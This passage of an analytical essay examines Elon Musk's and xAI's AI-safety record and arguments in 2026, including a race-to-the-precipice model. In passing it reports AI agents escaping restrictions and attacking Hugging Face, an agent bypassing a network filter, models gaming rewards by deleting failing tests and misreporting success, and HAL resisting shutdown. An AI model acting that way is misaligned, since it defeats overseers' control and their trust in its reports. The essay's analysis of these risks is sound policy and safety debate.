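This was fairly close to what Musk had asked for in 2023, except that now the head of a leading laboratory was proposing it.

### "Dario is right"

Musk replied to the essay within hours, writing "Dario is right." The press took this as support for slowing down. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) described it that way, and four days later *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) still listed Musk among the leaders who had said that AI development needed to slow.

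By then Musk had explained that he meant something narrower. On 14 September (the 15th in Chinese reports), at a summit held by the podcast All-In, a host asked him whether Amodei was right about the danger or about the remedy. Musk replied that he had meant the danger, which was already very great and might grow exponentially unless companies got better at safety. He said he had tried to clarify this on X, but far fewer people noticed. *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* (李) gives an abridged transcript in Chinese.

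Musk's tone had changed since July. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he recorded his relaxed interview with The Economist the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In September he urged people to read the details. He told the summit that the agents had attacked for a week and that OpenAI had not noticed for a week. He exaggerated the length of the attack, which took place on 11–13 July according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), but OpenAI did take until 20 July to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

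Musk concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions. If so, this should apply to Grok too, and xAI had stopped publishing its test of such behaviour.

The hosts also asked how AI could get from hacking computers to killing everyone. Musk's example was an AI that seized control of military systems and, in the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's account, ordered a nuclear launch. A host objected that such systems are not connected to the internet, and Musk answered that they presumably still get software updates. Updates could give an attacker a way in, but the attacker would still have to corrupt one unnoticed and then get past the people who authorise a launch. Musk joked that the death rate was holding steady at 100% when a host asked whether everyone would be dead in ten years.

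### Letting competitors grade the homework

Musk proposed that the leading companies test one another's models before release. He had suggested this in July, when he said that "the competitors can keep each other honest", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*. At the summit he said that a company could give its competitors access through an API, which would let them send a model questions and tasks without receiving a copy of it. Each competitor would run its own safety tests. If they found a problem and the developer did not fix it, they could announce that they thought the model unsafe, as Türkiye Gazetesi reports in *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka için korkutan uyarı*.

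Musk argued that developers overlook their own mistakes, as writers do when they proofread their own books. He also worried that a company could keep adjusting a model until it passed a familiar test without making it any safer. Unfamiliar tests from several competitors would be harder to game. On trade secrets, he thought access logs would show whether a tester had tried to copy the model. He compared the arrangement to the American film industry's ratings, which the studios created to keep government censors away. But he conceded that Congress might one day set up a regulator, a partial return to his 2017 position.

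The proposal has merit because competitors know where these models tend to fail and have good reason to look hard for failures. But they also have reason to exaggerate, since public alarm could delay a rival's product, or to go easy on each other if they expect the same treatment in return.

The timing is a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so a check by competitors shortly before release might well have come too late. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which would suit that case better because they could see how a company trains its models and uses them internally. Neither plan fixes the weakness of the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are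 hard to apply outside the settings in which researchers obtained them.

xAI did not need anyone's agreement to go first. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) includes it among the companies that Musk said could open their models to competitors. A week after the summit, xAI released Grok 4.7, and Deutscher's report on the launch mentions no test by a competitor. Musk could reply that a one-sided offer would have given his rivals an early look at Grok for nothing. But it would have cost xAI very little, because anyone can buy access to the model once it is out.

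OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have got further with cross-testing than Musk, its most prominent advocate. On the day Grok 4.7 came out, The Information reported that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and would keep none of the data. Because the deal would cover models already on sale, it would catch problems later than Musk's plan would. Neither Rai nor Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports a signed agreement or names xAI as a party.

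xAI is also missing from the group that Kitson (2026) describes in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. By mid-September those three had been working together for several weeks. It is unclear whether they left xAI out or xAI preferred to stay out.

### Musk's remarks from October to December

Musk's statements over the following months are hard to read as a policy. On 10 October he used the word "psychosis" for his reaction to AI developments, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026). A week later, Allen (2026) reported in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* that Musk thought the American government could not close its budget deficit from within and would need AI to do it.

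In mid-November, Musk praised Anthropic's staff as principled at The New York Times's DealBook Summit. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, and he said he would end the contracts if he felt Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world" (Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO* reports the exchange). This was the closest he came that autumn to saying what he would do about a specific danger, but it concerned a competitor's conduct, and he did not explain what would count as terrible.

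Around the same time, somebody on X suggested that Anthropic might build the superintelligence it feared. Musk answered that the most entertaining outcome was the most likely, "especially if ironic". On 22 November he declared that superintelligence had arrived. He was responding to an Anthropic researcher who had announced that he and Claude, the company's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence in the post. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who doubts such claims, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions.

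Musk may have been speaking loosely. If he meant what he said, he believed there was now a system intelligent enough to try to escape, and he had an urgent reason to ask what his own company should do differently. Instead, in an interview on 1 December, he suggested as a consolation that people could serve as a safeguard if digital minds turned out to be fragile.

### What xAI did

xAI released Grok 4.7 nine days after "Dario is right". The company said it had strengthened the model's safeguards, and Deutscher relays its claim of a record on LatchBio, which tests whether a model blocks malicious biology research. That protects against people who misuse Grok. It has little to do with the escaping agents that had alarmed Musk at the summit.

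xAI kept working on its next models. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Grok 4.8 had completed the first phase of training by 10 November and that Musk planned to offer it to a limited group of users that week. Grok 5 was also in training, according to a SpaceX filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

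Grok 4.8 had still not come out by late November. The delay coincided with the slowdown at other laboratories, but Musk gave different reasons for it. He called the model "not yet incredible" and said that engineers had spent time cleaning its training data and rewriting the software that trains and runs it.

None of these reports mentions a safety pause at xAI, a published report on an incident like OpenAI's, or an outside evaluator working inside the company. This doesn't prove that there was none. A company can pause quietly, and California's law requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. xAI may also have had no escape to report. But Anthropic's break-ins went back to April and the company disclosed them only at the end of July, so such incidents can stay hidden from the public for months. A secret pause also wouldn't persuade competitors that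 they could slow down too.

xAI did join one common undertaking. On 29 September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the signing in *AISN #83*, a newsletter co-written by xAI's own safety adviser. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) adds that they agreed to a board committee.

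The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. If xAI follows it, the auditor would be the most important change, because the company has never named an outsider who examined Grok for signs of loss of control. The committee would be a weaker check at SpaceX than at most companies, since Musk controls the shareholder vote.

### How the others behaved

| Company | What its leaders said | What it did from July to November |
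|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down | Paused training, shelved a model and brought in outside evaluators, but released GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Called for the slower pace | Paused some training and let evaluators in, but released several models |
| Google | Proposed an industry body to test models | Worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety, and announced a new leading model with restricted access |
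| Meta | Saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown | Delayed a model over safety and security |
| xAI | Called the danger very great and proposed mutual testing | Released Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, and went on training their successors |

OpenAI gave up the most. In September one of its agents bypassed a network filter during training, and the company said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company then dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In November it brought in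 teams from Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do by themselves.

OpenAI's agents carried out the summer's most serious attack, and California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that it had failed to contain them. OpenAI disputes the allegation. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after saying the model was its first to reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

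Anthropic's record is harder to contrast with xAI's. In February it had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and two stronger models on 9 November. In its share prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Judged by releases alone, xAI was slower than Anthropic after 12 September.

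xAI and Anthropic differed more clearly in how much outsiders could see. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, so they can check whether it is being careful, though it can have specified confidential information redacted from what they publish. Nobody outside xAI is known to have comparable access to its systems.

### Does a laboratory that is behind need to pause?

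Musk can reasonably answer that a pause matters most for the most capable models, because new dangers should appear in them first. If the public can already use a better system from Anthropic, another Grok model adds little risk. Musk told the All-In summit that OpenAI and Anthropic were the two leaders, and in November he said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5. Amodei had also directed his appeal at the frontier.

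But a model can trail in general ability and still be good at the kind of hacking involved in the July incident. On a test of exploiting software flaws that month, Grok 4.5 came close to the best model in xAI's comparison. Whether a capable hacking agent escapes also depends heavily on how well its developer contains it, which has nothing to do with how the developer ranks against its competitors.

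A close follower also affects what the leaders do. Musk said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily slow down without losing the lead to the other. Any company catching up quickly creates the same pressure. Under its February policy, Anthropic will hold back only if it is well ahead.

A company that is behind can still delay a model. Musk's ranking put Meta behind too, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Yet ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he said Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

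At most, the argument excuses xAI for continuing to train. It is no reason to limit outside evaluators' access, because a laboratory can grant it without slowing down. The argument would also stop applying once xAI caught up. Musk predicted in November that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but he is not reported to have said that xAI would slow down then.

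## Does the need to catch up with rivals explain the gap?

xAI's late start might account for its whole record, and not only for what it did in 2026. On this view, Musk fears AI as much as he says he does. His company has skimped on precautions because it started years after its rivals and can't affect the outcome until it catches up.

### Taking part or watching

Musk described his reasoning in June 2025, at an event for young founders run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Elon Musk:數位超級智慧、多行星生命、如何發揮作用* (2025), a Chinese translation of the talk, he says he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *The Terminator* come true. He says he then realised that both would arrive whether or not he worked on them, and he preferred to be a participant rather than a spectator.

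Many people share Musk's premise. When the pause letter came out in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton objected that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem", according to Fortune (2023). But Hinton left Google that year to warn people about AI, so a person can accept the premise without founding a laboratory.

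The case for hurrying also assumes that how superhuman AI turns out depends partly on who builds it, and that a company far behind has little influence because nobody copies its safety methods or waits for its consent. On these assumptions, the company has to catch up before its caution can matter, and each week it spends on precautions for a mediocre model delays that. The mediocre model probably won't kill anyone. Somebody who sincerely feared AI might therefore rush now and intend to be careful later.

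xAI was under real pressure to catch up with its rivals. In the same talk, Musk said suppliers told xAI in 2024 that a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips would take 18 to 24 months to build. He decided that xAI could not compete if it took longer than six months. The company found a disused appliance factory in Memphis with a tenth of the electricity it needed, rented generators to make up the difference, and rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling equipment in the United States.

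In an August 2026 address to Cursor's staff, Musk gave the danger of AI as a reason to race. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* relays The Information's account of the address, which is based on five unnamed insiders. The Information paraphrased him as saying that SpaceX had to "build the technology before other companies did" because of the coming loss of control. He also told the staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing.

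Those last remarks are a reason to catch up even if AI is harmless, so it is hard to tell how much the safety argument mattered. Musk also seems to have left out that argument's most important step. As Landymore points out, he didn't claim that his company could be trusted to build AI more safely than the others. Without that claim, overtaking rivals may change only who owns the dangerous system.

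Musk warned the state governors about this kind of pressure from shareholders in 2017 (Fortune, 2017), and he is the shareholder with the power to apply it at xAI.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race between several teams to build the first true AI might affect safety. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

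Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0 and chooses a safety level of 0.8. Its score is 0.2, and the chance of disaster also happens to be 0.2. A follower with a capability of 0.7 can beat that score only by choosing a safety level below 0.5. If it does, it wins, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.2 to more than 0.5.

Whether the follower would take that gamble depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If the follower in the example lets the leader win, it can expect 0.8 × (1 − *e*). If it cuts its safety to just under 0.5 and wins, it can expect just under 0.5. These payoffs are about equal when *e* is 0.375. So a follower that considers a rival's success at least five-eighths as good as its own should stay careful, and one that values it less should gamble.

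The leader can do this sum too. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader lowers its own safety until the follower has nothing to gain by undercutting it. Its safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here are the results for a lead of 0.3:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
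| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In this version the follower never wins, but it still raises the risk by making the leader hurry, whatever its intentions. This is a difficulty for Musk's argument, though only the team in second place has this effect, and xAI may well be further back.

The catch-up explanation fits better with another version, in which each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams then choose less safety. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each sets its safety at half its capability, so the leader in the example would choose 0.5 and the follower 0.35. Real laboratories are between the two versions, because they can test each other's released models but not unreleased ones.

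Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a great deal. In it, for instance, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and the teams make their choices at once instead of reacting over time. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested adding a government regulator. The discussion also included the argument that developers may need some safety just to make a product that works.

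The model also assumes a single prize. Musk doesn't seem to expect one, since he predicted in his June 2025 talk that there would be between five and about ten leading AIs, perhaps four of them American. If he's right, a company that finishes third is still among the leaders and has less reason to take risks to finish first.

For judging xAI, the model's biggest omission is precautions that take little time. It treats every gain in safety as an equal loss of speed. That may be roughly true of delaying an AI model for months of tests, but it isn't true of publishing the name of the organisation that ran the tests.

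### How far behind is xAI?

Musk has a strong incentive to promote Grok, so his admission in November 2026 that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Opus 5.5 is strong evidence that it trails. He called the Anthropic model "a masterpiece", IBTimes UK reported. Grok 5 is also late. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in January, Musk said it would come in the first quarter of the year. In November he was still predicting that it would overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months, but Anthropic had already released two stronger models.

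The New York Times published the most direct evidence on 23 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), the newspaper reported that in August Musk had renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He shared data showing that the company trailed its competitors in AI and told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (2026) quotes his warning that anyone who wasted chips "while we are failing to compete" would have to leave immediately.

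The name may have been partly a taunt to make people work harder, and IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) notes that the change was temporary. But Mike Nicolls, who runs the AI division, also told a staff meeting in November that the company was falling behind Anthropic. The company had stopped work on its AI companions in September, and in November it broke up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. Musk didn't dispute the report about the chat, but complained that the newspaper was "posting the obvious".

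*Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an analyst who estimated in May that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. xAI's own programmers had often used Anthropic's Claude instead of Grok, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Gizmodo.

Capability rankings put Grok closer to the front. In August, Forkast placed Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a composite measure of intelligence. Forkast isn't a strong source, and OpenAI began releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra three weeks later. Still, xAI seems close enough to the leaders for a race to make sense, at least just after it releases a model.

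This explanation depends on how close xAI is to its rivals. In the example above, a follower with a capability below 0.2 would lose to the careful leader even if it took no precautions, so it would gain nothing by being reckless. If xAI couldn't compete, the race would be a poor excuse for skipping safety work. Musk doesn't appear to think xAI is that far behind. After SpaceX's prospectus revealed that xAI was renting out its data centres, he wrote "I will never give up. Never", according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). By August, SpaceX had paid $60 billion for Cursor.

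### Renting computers to a rival

Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built in a hurry to train Grok. SpaceX agreed to the lease in May 2026, three months after Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". He explained that this time nobody had set off his "evil detector". According to IBTimes UK, the lease covers about 325,000 chips in Colossus and its newer neighbour, Colossus II. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and the agreement runs to May 2029, with a 90-day notice period.

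The arrangement appears to have grown since. The New York Times put Anthropic's commitment at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the contracted capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December, according to its prospectus. Google also has a lease, for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a SpaceX filing.

A company trying to catch up could have sensible reasons to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Bloomberg (2026) reported that SpaceX's own teams had trouble using Colossus 1, which ran at closer to the speed of its slowest hardware than its fastest. Musk had said in 2025 that his Memphis training centre held three types of chip. Leasing it out brought in money while SpaceX kept newer facilities for its own models. The AI division lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and three months of Anthropic's original rent would more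 than cover that. Musk also said he had warned that "we might need it back at some point".

The pressure to catch up with rivals can't make the Colossus 1 lease a safety precaution, because the lease gave Anthropic, a leading laboratory, the means to go faster just when it was short of computing power. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) describes the shortage as severe and the deal as helping to relieve it. Anthropic had other suppliers, as the title of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows, so it would presumably have found the capacity eventually, but Colossus 1 was already built.

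Musk might say that the lease gives him influence. He wrote on X that SpaceX had kept the right to take its computers back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". The Algorithmic Bridge's *Elon Musk, Kingmaker* interprets the deal similarly, comparing him to a player who can no longer win a game but can decide who does. If that is right, it undermines the original argument for xAI, because Musk can affect the outcome without a leading model.

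It is doubtful how much influence Musk has. Roytburg could not establish whether the clause is in the contract, and without it SpaceX might have to give the ordinary 90 days' notice, which is far too long to wait when a system is dangerous. Pulling out would also be expensive, since Anthropic accounted for roughly 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The race model offers one defence of renting computers to Anthropic, which is that it might make everyone safer if Anthropic is in front. When capabilities are public, a bigger lead allows the leader to be more careful. At an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 0.7 to 0.6. But the defence depends on who is in front and whether the runner-up gets the same help. It would also give xAI a reason to stop trying to catch up, and Musk isn't known to have made the argument.

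### Which precautions would have slowed xAI down?

If the need to catch up with rivals explains xAI's safety record, the company should have skimped mainly on precautions that would have slowed it down or occupied its engineers. It should have had little reason to avoid precautions that took little time or work.

| Precaution | Cost to a company in a hurry | xAI's record |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model after a worrying test | Weeks or months | No known case |
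| Staffing a safety team | Engineers who could be improving Grok | Two or three people for most of 2025 |
| Publishing a model card at release | Days | Late for Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 |
| Naming outsiders who test for loss of control | Almost nothing | Never done |
| Keeping a published limit on a test | Nothing until a model fails | Dropped in June 2026 |

The catch-up explanation works best for the small safety team. Former employees described an order to catch OpenAI whatever it took and engineers' warnings about poorly tested features, according to CzechCrunch's *Musk posedlý odplatou přichází o klíčové mozky*. When Grok 4 appeared, Hetzner wrote that Musk had put speed before safety in his eagerness to overtake Altman. Good engineers are scarce, and a company that thinks it is losing will want most of them working on the product.

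xAI had computing power to spare, however. Colossus ran at less than half its capacity in 2025, according to the New York Times report. That year, xAI released Grok 3 with no known safety results and Grok 4 six weeks before its model card. Training a large model requires a huge number of chips to work in step, which xAI evidently found difficult, but testing a finished model requires far fewer. xAI could have run many more safety tests on idle chips without taking any away from Grok's training.

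Competition with rivals explains a small team better than it explains a late model card. The card for Grok 4.5 came out six days after the model, so xAI could have released them together by delaying the model less than a week. Musk evidently thinks the industry can accept a delay of that length, since the peer-review plan that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported would give competitors a week or two with each new model. He also held Grok 4.8 back that autumn because it was "not yet incredible", so xAI is able to delay a release over quality.

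The timing doesn't fit this explanation well either. xAI was still behind in November 2025, when it published the Grok 4.1 card on the day of the model's release. It published its only known audit for loss of control, on Grok 4.20, in April 2026, a few weeks after Musk had said that the company needed rebuilding. If being behind had stopped xAI from doing such work, this was an odd moment to start. The next two cards included no such audit, but xAI had already been racing its rivals when it published the first one.

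Musk ranks only OpenAI and Anthropic in front, so by his account Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are behind too. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and xAI does not. xAI may have wanted to join and been unable to. Meta delayed a model on safety grounds while it was trying to catch up. G42, whose framework came third in SaferAI's assessment (with SaferAI's own help), was not a leader in the race either. None of these companies is a perfect match for xAI, since most are older and have more staff, but they show that a company can be behind and still take some of the precautions that xAI didn't.

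Leading AI companies also cut corners on safety. In early 2025, when OpenAI and Google were ahead of xAI, both published safety reports about three weeks late. Competition probably makes the whole industry more careless, as the race model predicts, but pressure on every company can't by itself explain why xAI was usually worse.

That leaves the precautions at the bottom of the table. Some outside testers may prefer to stay anonymous, but xAI hasn't said so, and printing a name takes no time. The limit on lying is the clearest case. A limit takes time if a model fails and the company has to fix it, so a company that expected to fail might want to drop it. But Grok 4.20 had scored 27% on xAI's modified version of the test, well under the 50% limit. Dropping the limit two months later saved xAI no time on that model, and it left no published limit for future Grok models to meet.

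## Does Musk have a different idea of what makes AI safe?

Musk may not think those easy precautions make AI safer. Since 2023 he has argued that caring about the truth is what makes an AI safe, and that much of what other labs call safety work teaches it to lie. Anyone who believed that would have little patience with filters and refusals, whether or not their company was behind its competitors.

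### From TruthGPT to "appreciation of beauty"

Musk set out the idea in an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson in April 2023, less than a month after the pause letter became public. He accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", which Gizmodo took to mean that the company had made ChatGPT politically correct. Fortune (2023) also reported his complaint that the chatbot had a liberal bias. He planned an alternative called TruthGPT, which would try to understand the nature of the universe. According to Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*, he thought this "might be the best path to safety" because an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to annihilate people, who are an interesting part of it. The Decoder (2023) reported that he compared this with the way humans let chimpanzees live.

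When Musk launched xAI that July, TechCentral reported that the company would try to make its AI "maximally curious" instead of explicitly programming morality into it. Two days later, according to Hawley's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, Musk objected that programming a morality into an AI can produce the opposite morality. He called this the "Waluigi problem", after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. He expected some of his AI's answers to offend people, and suggested that on matters of opinion it could explain which answer follows from which assumptions.

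Musk has held this view since. Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, quotes him calling strict adherence to truth "the only way" to build safe AI. Tech Policy Press notes that he was still describing Grok as truth-seeking on 8 July 2025, the day Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

In January 2026 Musk added beauty to truth and curiosity as values for AI. On the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he said truth would prevent AI from going insane, curiosity would lead it to foster any form of sentience, and a sense of beauty would make for a great future. Six days later he wrote on X that Grok's goals were eternal curiosity about "the deeper truth" and appreciation of beauty, as QOSHE's *Elon Musk’s Alternate Grok Reality* (2026) reports. He may have added beauty because truth and curiosity no longer seemed enough to him, or just because he liked how it sounded.

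"Truth-seeking" covers at least three qualities, and a system can have one without the others. An accurate system has true beliefs, an honest one says what it believes, and a curious one tries to find out more. A good spy, for example, is accurate and curious but not honest. Musk has one argument for honesty and another for curiosity, and the two arguments need separate tests.

### Why HAL killed the crew

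Musk's favourite illustration is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He retold the story in February 2026, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep its nature secret from them. It concluded that it had to deliver them dead. The argument Musk draws from this goes roughly as follows:

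1. A developer who makes an AI politically correct trains it to say things that it doesn't believe.
2. An AI that has to say what it doesn't believe must work from contradictory principles.
3. A powerful AI with contradictory principles may resolve the contradiction in some terrible way, as HAL did.
4. So making an AI politically correct is dangerous.

Political correctness does distort some answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone and reject Musk's plan, agree that companies train models not to offend and that this makes the answers evasive and perhaps biased (*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). But a refusal, such as Grok declining to explain how to make sarin, isn't a lie, because it contains no claim that the model takes to be false. Even a slanted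 answer may be sincere if the model learned from slanted material. Training for political correctness teaches dishonesty only if the model would answer differently under neutral questioning, which is roughly what MASK tests.

HAL's contradiction came from an order to keep a secret. Commercial AI systems have to keep secrets all the time, such as customers' passwords. They can also receive contradictory orders unrelated to honesty. For example, a company might tell an agent to finish a job whatever happens and also never to exceed its permissions. Removing political correctness from a model would not resolve any of these conflicts.

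HAL starts killing the crew after it learns that they plan to disconnect it, so the film works just as well as a warning about machines that resist being switched off.

One experiment gives Musk's fear some support. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training a model in one narrow kind of deceit can therefore affect its behavior more broadly, but this doesn't show that training a model to be tactful about politics has the same effect.

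The most serious gap, which Patel raised with Musk, is that models can learn to deceive without any political training. Much of a modern model's training consists of solving problems for a reward, which it can sometimes get by cheating, for instance by deleting a test its program would have failed and then reporting success. People can catch this now, but they may not be able to once a model designs things they don't understand. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since a rocket engine either works or it doesn't. Patel replied that a model could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk said that it would at least have to know what was physically real. That answer defends accuracy but concedes the point about honesty that the HAL argument depends on.

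### People and rocks

Musk's other argument is more hopeful:

1. A developer can build a superintelligent AI that wants above all to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.
3. It would preserve whatever it found interesting.
4. So it would preserve humanity.

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), published on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputes the assumption that anyone could build such an AI. Developers shape a model by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, but many different goals fit the same rewards. Suppose xAI rewarded an AI for acting curious, and it uncovered Mayan cities and sent probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned to love discovery or to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and either goal would have produced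 the same behaviour in training. An AI with the second goal could eventually destroy the solar system, because an empty one leaves nothing unknown.

Alexander granted that every laboratory has this problem, whatever goal it chooses, but he thought xAI would find it harder. A laboratory that builds obedient AI can practise on products that people want now, while a maximally curious AI has no obvious use in office work. xAI has avoided this extra difficulty, but only because it went on to build an ordinary assistant that follows instructions. Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and that trying was better than not trying.

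Musk defends the claim that people are interesting by comparing Earth with Mars, which he says is boring by comparison because it has only rocks. Patel objected that an AI might turn the same matter into something more interesting than people. Musk then gave the best version of his argument, which is that wiping out humanity would free only enough resources for a minuscule increase in the number of near-identical robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity developed. This version requires only that people be interesting enough to justify the few resources needed to keep them, even if they aren't the most interesting thing in the universe.

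But a superintelligence would have options besides people and robots. It could scan everyone, as Alexander suggests, and run simulations of them, which might provide most of the information using fewer resources. Or it might study human happiness for a thousand years and then replace humans with intelligent lizards.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that an AI would preserve what it finds interesting. Alexander notes that plenty of scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to testing how long rats swim before they drown. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

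Musk's own chimpanzee example has the same problem. He told Patel that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected areas instead. Patel pointed out that humans were not expanding the chimpanzees' territory. Chimpanzees are endangered, and the human curiosity that led to reserves also led laboratories to experiment on them for decades, because they resemble people so closely.

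Alexander also argues that making an AI curious wouldn't avoid the Waluigi problem. If a small disturbance could flip an AI's goal into its opposite, it could turn a curious AI into one that preferred dull moon dust to people. But he sees little evidence that the problem is common in practice, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and it didn't become a Nazi.

### Intelligence and goals

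Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, gave these worries a general form. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. For example, two systems could have all the available facts about a virus, one with the goal of curing the disease and the other with the goal of spreading it. Any further discovery would make each better at its task but give neither a reason to change goals, because even a complete list of facts about the virus wouldn't include an instruction about what to do with them.

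The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that AI systems will have bad goals. It also doesn't refute Musk directly, because he proposes to choose a goal for the AI and doesn't expect intelligence to supply one. But it does mean that "Grok will be good" doesn't follow from "Grok knows the truth". The essay *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes valuing truth as a means to something else from valuing it for its own sake. People mostly value truth as a means, and an AI that did the same could want anything. An AI that valued truth for its own sake would object to an experiment that killed its subjects only if the experiment taught it too little. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient way of producing truths.

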